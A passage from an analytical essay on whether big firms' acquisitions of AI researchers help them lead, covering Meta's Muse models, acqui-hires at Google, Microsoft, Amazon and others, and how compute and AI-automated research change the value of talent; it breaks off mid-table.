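| October 12 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| October 27, after a revision of the tests | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
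| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

Scores in different rows can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests as models improve. The gap between the two models is more informative. When Muse Wonder Full launched, it was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder set of tests, most of them with questions or answers that developers can't see in advance. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored at most 50, which put it at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. It did come first on one of the revised index's nine tests, which measures how well models work with professional documents.

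Muse Spark 1.3 was among the best models in September with a score of 62, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives it 37 on the revised index, below the median of 44 for models in its price range. Other companies' models also lost ground. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, fell from 60 to 32. The older tests apparently understated the gap between the leaders and everyone else, so Meta was probably further behind in September than its ranking suggested.

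The 21-point gap in November understates Meta's best work, because it compares the standard Muse Wonder, rather than Muse Wonder Full, with the new leader in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. But developers can build only the standard version into their own products, since Meta offers Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding service. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) describes the models as competitive but held back by their pricing and a lack of support for businesses.

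The standard version was also expensive for its performance, at $6.95 per task on the revised index, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Meta did better with small models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 for about a third of the cost. This may suit Meta well, since a company that wants to offer an assistant to billions of people needs one that is cheap to run.

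Results vary by type of work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Muse Wonder came fourth with 6%, behind three Claude models and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 4.8%. The best model scored only 10.8%. Overall, Meta had joined the group of companies close behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How many people use Muse?

Muse quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's American app store, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. Dina reports that it had passed 10 million users by early November. This is a fast start for a new product, but it is small by the standards of Meta, which says that billions of people use its products. If that means two billion, Muse had reached about half a percent of them, although it had been available for only two months and had launched only in the United States.

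The figures also don't show how many people keep using Muse, or how much they use it. A user who tries an assistant once is worth little to Meta, while one who relies on it every day might be hard for a competitor to win back.

Muse Wonder's quality can't explain the early growth, because Meta released the model in October and didn't add it to the assistant right away. People who signed up in September were using earlier models, and many may have come because of the app's design or Meta's publicity. Meta's distribution could therefore make Muse a success even if the company's models stay behind the leaders.

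### Who left, and after how long?

Some recruits left before the laboratory released anything. *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that two researchers had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. They are unlikely to have contributed much to the Muse models.

Tulloch stayed about eleven months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported his departure on September 9, 2026, the day after the Muse launch, and wrote that he had delayed it until the product was out. He had worked in TBD Lab, which had released four versions of Muse Spark by then. His reasons and plans were unclear. Tulloch had previously spent more than a decade at Facebook, so Meta was partly paying to rehire a former employee, as Google was with Noam Shazeer.

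Meta released Muse Wonder a month after he left. This suggests the project didn't depend on him in its last weeks, but much of the work on a large model is done months before release. If his departure has an effect, it is more likely to appear in the models Meta releases in 2027.

Hiring a researcher who soon leaves can still be worth the money if colleagues learn the recruit's methods. But Singh and Agrawal found that recruits often remain the main users of their own ideas. If that is true at Meta, the company will have to keep hiring to maintain its position. It was still buying teams in November 2026, when Conductor's staff joined the laboratory.

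### Would Meta have recovered without the new people?

The campaign's effect is the difference between what Meta achieved and what its old staff would have achieved with the same money. Muse Spark scored 52, which is 34 points more than the better Llama 4 model, but nobody can observe how much of that gain the old staff would have made without the new hires. The new hires added only 7 points if the old staff could have reached 45 by using reasoning methods and more computing power, but 27 if the old staff would have stopped at 25.

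A sceptic would put the old staff's score near the top of that range, because Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in 2026 and useful methods were spreading through the whole industry. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes eight days in July when new models from several companies, including Meta, sharply reduced the cost of good performance. On the revised index, the standard Muse Wonder scored two points less than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company far smaller than Meta. The sceptic would conclude that Meta paid extraordinary prices for progress that others made for less money, and that it still didn't take the lead.

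A defender of the hiring campaign would reply that money alone had not been enough. When Llama 4 disappointed, Meta already had a famous laboratory and was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure. After it brought in new people, its models improved within nine months and kept improving. The larger budget may also have depended on the hiring, since Zuckerberg might not have committed $100 billion or more to a team he didn't trust. On this view, the recruits made the investment work and cost little compared with it.

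The defender has the better case that the hiring helped Meta catch up. Meta's earlier failure is some evidence that its old organisation could not use its resources well, although new management and a fresh start could have helped even with the same researchers. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead after the spending, so the sceptic has the better case that the hiring did not make Meta a leader.

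The eighteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder are long enough to show that a rich company can rebuild a laboratory quickly, but too short to show whether Meta can replace its recruits, since many have not yet had time to leave. Meta could also hire from other laboratories that had already trained the people and tested many of the methods it needed.

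## How have other AI leaders combined bought talent with their own research?

Many of the people large firms have hired through acquisitions and similar deals since 2024 developed their skills at Google. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection co-founded DeepMind. David Luan of Adept and both founders of Character.AI had worked on language models at Google, and Jonathan Ross of Groq had helped design Google's first AI chip. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were therefore partly buying experience that Google had paid for. How much each has gained from that experience depends on what else the firm had.

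### Google: DeepMind, the transformer and Gemini

Researchers who joined Google through acquisitions have long contributed to its own research. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company made up of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, then wrote an influential paper on machine translation with Oriol Vinyals, whom Google had recently hired, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of the Google Brain laboratory. Their method was a forerunner of the transformer, which eight Google researchers published in 2017. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, and by 2023 all eight transformer researchers had left too.

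Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and then paid for years of research that brought in little money. DeepMind reported its first annual profit for 2020, and its income came from other Alphabet companies. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, and the combined lab builds the Gemini models. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has been at the forefront of nearly all of Google's AI work since the purchase, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

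Some of the people who came with DeepMind stayed much longer than acquired staff usually do. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who led the development of Gemini 4, began running Google DeepMind in August 2026. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*), so he joined shortly before Google bought it.

Kavukcuoglu took over at a bad time. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic in the same week in June. On the day of Kavukcuoglu's promotion, Gemini's two technical co-leads, Jeff Dean and Vinyals, left to found a startup called Discovery Loop with Le and another senior engineer, Sanjay Ghemawat. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's next large model,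 Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its planned June release.

Eight weeks later, Google was among the leaders again. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the first Gemini 4 model 53 points on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. In late October, after a revision of the index, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 18, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken it, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google third with 61. Google did even better with ordinary users, whose votes gave its models the top three places for text on Arena (formerly LMArena), according to 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's ranking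 for agents, however.

### Was Gemini's recovery due to buying or to research?

The best case for buying talent is in coding. Google's 2025 deal with Windsurf brought in the startup's chief executive, Varun Mohan, who now leads Antigravity, Google's software for coding agents, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026). Carbon ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 in Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, an area where Google had long been weak. Artificial Analysis ran Carbon inside Antigravity, so Mohan's group may deserve some of the credit. But the test scores the model and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

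The Windsurf team had not closed Google's gap in coding by the summer of 2026, when Google agreed to pay for Mechanize's staff as well. Mechanize makes practice tasks for coding models. According to The Next Web, each task consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. The startup's co-founder joined DeepMind in August, probably too late to contribute much to Argon or Carbon, though his team could have helped with later models.

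The effect of Shazeer's return to Google is harder to judge. He co-led Gemini, and much of the work on Gemini 4 must already have been under way when he left, but Google has not published who contributed what.

Carbon's lead on the index came from complex reasoning, knowledge and science rather than coding. DeepMind had worked on these subjects for years before the recent deals, under leaders such as Kavukcuoglu, so the recovery probably came more from Google's own laboratory than from its purchases since 2024. But Google had bought the core of that laboratory in 2014, so its own research also depended on an acquisition. That purchase worked because Google funded the researchers for twelve years and kept enough of them.

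### Microsoft: from OpenAI's models to its own

Microsoft built its early lead in AI products on research by OpenAI, in which it began investing in 2019. It put OpenAI's models into its office software, its cloud service and Copilot. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) on its own. The Inflection team therefore spent much of its early time at Microsoft on the consumer version of Copilot. The team released its first large language model trained entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, 17 months after the Inflection deal.

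Microsoft's models improved quickly in 2026, after new terms with OpenAI left the company free to compete directly (Sweezy, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, 2026). At its developer conference, Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1. The company claimed that people preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 in coding (Tech Times, *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less*, 2026). Both Claude models were about four months old. In July, Microsoft began using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps (Stan, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, 2026).

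In October, Microsoft finished pre-training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, when a model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the equivalent model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). This was a big step for a company that had relied on OpenAI. But OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra, and Microsoft still had to turn MAI-Base-2 into a finished product.

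The Inflection deal gave Microsoft the leaders of this effort, but later recruits also matter. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, as did other researchers the company hired. In an interview with Foley in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Farhadi described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. Microsoft has also lost researchers, including Sébastien Bubeck, who had led work on its small Phi models and went to OpenAI in 2024.

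Microsoft could also learn from its partner, OpenAI. Suleyman's comparison used technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that a company without expert researchers would have gained little from this information. The partnership also gave the new team time, because Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models while its own were still behind. A firm that relied only on the Inflection team would have had no leading model to offer for at least two and a half years.

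### Amazon: the Adept team and the stake in Anthropic

Amazon hired a team from Adept in June 2024 and built a new laboratory in San Francisco around it. The AGI Lab opened at the end of 2024, under Luan, to develop agents for businesses, and it produced Nova Act, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser. But Luan left in February 2026, about 20 months after the deal, and Amazon closed the laboratory in July, according to PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*. Amazon had also lost home-grown leadership in late 2025, when Rohit Prasad, a long-serving executive who had run the wider AI programme, left.

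Amazon also stopped most development of several of its Nova models but would keep them running for existing customers, according to 李 in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*. One of them, Nova Omni, had been a highlight of Amazon's annual cloud conference less than a year earlier. Amazon moved engineers and computing power to a single team under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined through a 2024 deal with the robotics startup Covariant. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon planned to present the team's first large model at the same conference in autumn 2026.

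Amazon therefore replaced one bought leader with another. It still gained something from the Adept deal, since it supports Nova Act and may have kept some of the engineers. But the deal did not give Amazon a lasting laboratory, whereas buying DeepMind gave Google one. Google left DeepMind largely independent for nine years before merging it with Google Brain, while the AGI Lab lasted less than two. Amazon may have had good reason to stop early, because its models were behind and it had limited computing power to share among them.

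Amazon is in a better position than you would expect from its own models because it has invested at least $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and Anthropic trains some of its models on Amazon's chips. The investment protects Amazon's profits because, if Anthropic does well, Amazon earns money from its shares and from the computing power Anthropic rents. But Amazon has little control over the next invention because Anthropic decides what to research. Anthropic can also sell its models through Amazon's competitors.

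### Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX

Apple got its first well-known AI product, the voice assistant Siri, by acquiring the startup behind it in 2010, and put it on the iPhone a year later. The startup's founders soon left, and two of them helped found Viv, another assistant startup, which Samsung bought in 2016. Apple later hired John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI. But in December 2025, after long delays to a better version of Siri, Apple announced that he would retire. That July, Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation models team, and several of his colleagues followed him.

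Apple then turned to Google's models. So far it has kept its strong position in phones without a leading AI model of its own, despite losing acquired and home-grown staff. This fits Teece's argument that the owner of complementary assets can profit from another firm's invention. But Apple depends on Google's willingness to keep supplying a competitor, and another company's assistant could eventually give people less reason to buy an iPhone.

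Nvidia sells chips, and its lead came mainly from its own graphics processors and the software it developed for them. It has added to these through acquisitions, most importantly of Mellanox in 2020, whose networking equipment connects thousands of chips into one large system. The Groq deal followed the same approach. Groq designs chips for running AI models rather than training them, and in March 2026, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced a Groq chip as part of its next computing platform. Designing an advanced chip takes longer than that, so Groq must have done most of the work before the deal. Nvidia has shown that it can sell what Groq had already developed, but the team's next chip will be better evidence of whether its people stay inventive.

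The Poolside team joined Nvidia in August 2026, too recently to judge the deal by the models it produces, but Nvidia has a good chance of keeping its new staff. Only 2.7% of its employees left in its 2024 financial year, probably in part because its rising share price had made their shares very valuable.

SpaceX got its AI division by acquiring xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. Musk had founded xAI in 2023 with eleven researchers, many of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Half of the twelve founders had left by mid-February 2026. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, a startup that makes a popular code editor, at a time of strong demand for such companies. Bankers told Lessin, for *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups*, that OpenRouter, which helps customers switch between AI models, had a record nine suitors.

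A report on Musk's first address to Cursor's staff carried the headline "Grok Is Falling Behind". Grok, the division's own model, still does well at some things. In Artificial Analysis' test of professional knowledge work, Grok 4.7 scored 1638 in late October, compared with 1609 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the overall index. SpaceX gets engineers from Cursor, but also customers and experience of how programmers use AI. If Grok improves, it will be hard to tell which of these was responsible.

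### How OpenAI and Anthropic rose

OpenAI and Anthropic held the first two places on the Intelligence Index in mid-November 2026. Both started by attracting people from established laboratories, and both depended on research and training that others had paid for. OpenAI recruited Sutskever from Google in 2015 and built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. Dario Amodei, who had worked at Google before joining OpenAI, left with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021.

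The new AI companies built their lead through their own research as well as hiring. OpenAI's researchers spent years training larger and larger versions of the same kind of model, and the company released GPT-3 five years after it was founded. Google had the transformer first and far more money, but it had a search business to protect. The new companies let researchers work on one goal and own shares that might become very valuable.

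Researchers still move from Google to these companies. Shazeer went to OpenAI to study new ways of building models, according to *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026). A large firm can keep a financial interest in the work of some researchers who leave by owning part of their new companies. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power, and Google also owns part of Anthropic. Like Amazon, Google may profit from what these researchers invent without being able to direct their work.

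OpenAI has lost many of its leaders, including the founders of Anthropic. Sutskever left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left to start Thinking Machines. Some of Murati's co-founders later returned to OpenAI. OpenAI remained a leading AI developer throughout, as Google did after losing the researchers who wrote the transformer paper. A laboratory with hundreds of trained researchers can apparently stay competitive for at least several years after losing a few famous ones.

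OpenAI and Anthropic now buy startups too, but mostly for purposes other than core model research. OpenAI bought io, a startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, to develop devices. In 2026 it set up a separate company to help businesses use AI and gave it $4 billion for acquisitions. That company bought Tomoro and then agreed to buy Northslope, whose hundreds of engineers build AI systems inside customers' businesses (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 because its coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun's software.

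In these cases, the leading firms mostly bought products, tools and ways to reach customers, while those that had fallen behind acquired talent to improve their models, as Microsoft did from Inflection, Amazon from Adept and Google from Mechanize. OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf only partly fits this pattern, since it would have brought in coding experts as well as a product.

### How much can eight firms show?

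Firms buy researchers when they have a weakness, so buyers may do worse than other firms even if every deal helps. This pattern therefore doesn't mean that buying researchers keeps a firm behind. For example, a firm that hires a team that raises its model's score from 40 to 50 still trails a firm that scores 60 and hired nobody.

Besides doing their own research, the two leaders are both young, had no older product to protect and raised enormous sums from investors. Any of these factors could help explain their success, and eight firms are too few to separate their effects. All eight are also survivors, because a list of well-known AI firms leaves out those that bought talent and then disappeared.

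These comparisons also depend on when they are made. In August 2026, Google's model was late and the company had just lost several of its leaders, so it would have seemed to be failing at both buying talent and doing research. By the end of October, it had the highest-ranked model. Amazon or SpaceX could also look very different in a year.

DeepMind shows that acquired researchers can stay and produce important work. OpenAI and Google have both lost prominent inventors and remained among the leaders. None of the eight firms reached the front in AI models by buying talent without also funding years of research, but eight cases can't prove that no firm could.

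| Firm | Main source of AI capability | What it bought | Who left | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own laboratories, including DeepMind | DNNresearch and DeepMind; teams from Character.AI, Windsurf and Mechanize | All eight transformer authors; Shazeer again; Jumper, Dean and Vinyals | Third on the Intelligence Index; first for text on Arena |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models, and increasingly its own | Inflection's team; a stake in OpenAI | Bubeck | Strong in products; its own models are catching up |
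| Amazon | Anthropic's models and its own Nova models | Teams from Adept and Covariant; a stake in Anthropic | Luan and Prasad | Strong in cloud services; rebuilding its own models |
| Apple | Google's models and its own devices | Siri and many small startups | Siri's founders; Pang and several colleagues | Strong in devices; no leading model of its own |
| Nvidia | Its own chips and software | Mellanox; teams from Groq, Enfabrica and Poolside | Few staff overall | Leads in AI chips |
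| SpaceX | Researchers whom xAI hired from other laboratories | xAI and Cursor | At least half of xAI's founders | Behind the leaders, but competitive on some tasks |
| OpenAI | Its own research, building on Google's transformer | io and Tomoro; agreed to buy Northslope | Anthropic's founders, Sutskever and Murati | In the top two on the Intelligence Index |
| Anthropic | Its own research, begun by former OpenAI staff | Bun | About one in five early recruits within two years | In the top two on the Intelligence Index |

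## Does talent still decide who leads when compute is scarce and AI does research?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both skilled researchers and huge amounts of compute, so their lead doesn't show which matters more. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI models now do some of the work that firms used to hire people for. Both facts affect how much a dominant firm can gain by buying talent.

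### How people and compute combine

Economists often describe research output with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be a firm's research compute, L its talent and F its research output. If both inputs have equal weight:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a firm can replace researchers with compute, or compute with researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research, but when σ is above 1, the firm can largely make up for the shortage by using more of the other input.

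Suppose a firm has one unit of each input and produces an output of 1. The table shows its output after it adds more.

| Talent | Compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited talent would only double the firm's original output, because researchers would be waiting for compute. With an elasticity of 2, adding talent could raise output without limit.

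Even when the elasticity is low, a firm with plenty of compute and few good researchers would gain a lot by hiring. This may help explain the recent AI deals. Suppose a startup has 10 units of talent and 1 of compute, and a large firm has the reverse. With an elasticity of 0.5, they produce a total of 3.6 separately and 11 combined. With an elasticity of 2, combining them raises the total only from 8.7 to 11. The startup could also rent compute instead of joining the large firm, if investors would pay for it.

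### Why two estimates for AI laboratories disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI that does research could improve itself rapidly without more compute.

Whitfill and Wu's main version counts raw compute. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so compute and people would be easy to substitute for each other.

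Their other version counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a laboratory's research compute grows 100-fold but its largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before, and each one has become more expensive relative to a researcher. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

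Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every firm and year. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on how headcount changed, and they acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong".

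The estimate of 2.58 is based on better data, but it also changes with the method. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell below 1, to 0.89. Adding training compute to the regression changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The data also included only 27 observations, and the headcounts included staff who did no research.

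Papers from autumn 2026 have not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, rather than estimates, an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still cites Whitfill and Wu on whether a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress, and lists human labour, data and training compute as other possible bottlenecks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that past data are hard to use because better methods and more compute arrived together, and because some methods need a lot of compute to be useful. The transformer, for example, improves performance greatly in large training runs but much less in small ones.

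### What AI firms spend on people and on compute

In the wider economy, people account for most of the cost of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data that put labour at about 70% of research and development spending. AI companies spend much more on compute, according to figures collected by the research group Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The 2026 figures for Anthropic come from its listing documents, as summarised in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

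| Company and period | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million for research and development | $48 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million for research and development | $72 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion for research and development | Less than $2.9 billion |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion for all purposes, including infrastructure | Less than $15.7 billion |

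The upper limits for Anthropic's staff costs are its operating expenses minus compute, so they also include its other non-compute expenses. The 2025 figures rely on press reports. In 2026 much of the compute served customers, so the last row doesn't compare researchers with the compute they used. But at MiniMax and Z.ai, research compute cost two and a half to three times as much as all employees, including those who did no research.

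Compute is also hard to get quickly. Sacra reports that Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute. Its purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. The shortage may ease, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. But a firm that wants to train a model this winter has to manage with the compute it has already secured.

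Researchers still matter when a company spends heavily on compute. An idea that saved 1% of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research and development compute in 2025 would have been worth $41 million, which could justify a very high salary. However, AI can find such ideas too. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%.

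### How much research AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who led a project. The share could also rise because Claude takes on many small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

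Anthropic also reported in its October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure counts code Claude wrote even when a person decided what to write, which helps explain why it is so much higher than 26%. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the company judged earlier in 2026 that Claude's code was roughly as good as its engineers' code.

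METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure what this work achieves. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

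Anthropic also reported in its securities filing that each engineer contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, so code has grown far more than progress has. In the earlier example, 45 times the talent with the same compute would raise output about twofold if the elasticity were 0.5, and about 15-fold if it were 2. The twofold increase is close to METR's estimate, but this is weak evidence of a low elasticity. Writing code is only part of research, much of the extra code may have little value, and Anthropic's compute also grew. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

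### If AI replaces most researchers

Suppose a firm has 1,000 researchers, and its AI does as much work as another 9,000. Hiring 100 more people would increase its research workforce by 1%, compared with 10% if it had no AI. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a firm can run depends on the quality of its algorithms and on its compute. The firm would then rely on compute for both its experiments and most of its workforce, so it might gain more from buying chips than from hiring. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, compute alone limits the pace of progress.

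A leader's advantage would also be more secure than one gained by hiring, because a firm owns its models but its researchers can leave for a competitor, as Noam Shazeer did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's listing documents as a plan built around AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't develop such AI.

Defensive hiring would protect a leader less, because an entrant that couldn't recruit enough people could rent AI to do the work. But the best models may not be for rent, since AI companies already use stronger models internally than they sell and could keep them from competitors for longer. A leader could then slow entrants by withholding a model or buying up compute, much as it might now by hiring researchers. Access to the best models would become a complementary asset, as compute already is.

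If AI systems did most of the research, a firm without a leading model would find it harder to catch up by hiring. In 2025 Meta could recruit people who knew how competitors trained their models. Had AI systems done most of that work, the recruits would have brought less know-how, and Meta would have had to start with weaker AI systems for research than its competitors had.

### If judgement stays scarce

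AI may instead take over running experiments while people still decide which ones to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this division of work at the company. OpenAI had built what it calls an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

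If compute is scarce and AI does much of the research, a few people could be worth more than before. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion a year on research compute and one in ten of its experiments produces something useful. A research leader who raised the success rate from 10% to 11% would add as many useful results as an extra $400 million of compute. If the budget grew to $16 billion, the same improvement would be worth $1.6 billion. A firm would then have more reason to bid for a few exceptional researchers and less reason to hire large teams, such as the 109 people Nvidia hired from Poolside.

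AI appears to be weaker at inventing methods than at improving results on a fixed target. In one experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23% in a week. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found much poorer results when they asked models to invent a training technique. They compared the models' ideas with a method, from a recent paper the models had not seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15% of that method's gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This test covers one invention, and the researchers who developed it presumably also had failed ideas that were never published.

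Judgement may not stay scarce for long, either. Anthropic tested whether Claude could suggest a better next step in research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The improvement is more informative than the level, because using only sessions where people went wrong makes Claude look better than it would across ordinary decisions. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing a research problem, and Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose problems.

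### What would separate the two possibilities

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines full automation as the point at which the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Even under this demanding definition, talent could decide which firm leads. If two firms had equally good models and the same amount of compute, one could still pull ahead because its staff made its progress 20% faster. Researchers could therefore remain worth acquiring for some time after AI had taken over most of the work.

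An experiment inside a laboratory would be more practical. Managers could randomly give some teams more compute, some more AI assistance and others an experienced researcher, then compare what each team achieved. Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate the elasticity with randomised trials, which would avoid much of the guesswork in their current data. Outsiders would learn from such experiments only if companies published the results, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that they might not.

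Outsiders could also watch pay and hiring. If AI is replacing researchers, the laboratories with the best models should recruit fewer people relative to their compute, and pay should fall for all but a few. If judgement is the bottleneck, the gap between the best-paid researchers and everyone else should widen as AI does more of the work. Pay is an imperfect guide because firms may still hire people to keep them from rivals, and a rising share price can inflate old pay packages.

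Researchers' departures may be more informative. As AI does more of the research, losing a well-known researcher should have less effect on the models a laboratory releases a year or two later. If such losses instead have a greater effect, even at laboratories with plenty of compute and strong models, those researchers were probably contributing something AI could not yet replace.

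## How long do technology leaders last, and does buying talent prolong their lead?

A firm seldom loses its lead because a star researcher leaves or a model is released late. But it runs some risk of losing the lead every year, and that risk accumulates over decades. If the risk is h each year, the chance of still leading after t years is (1 − h)^t.

| Yearly risk | Average length of lead | Still leading after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
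|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 36% | 13% |
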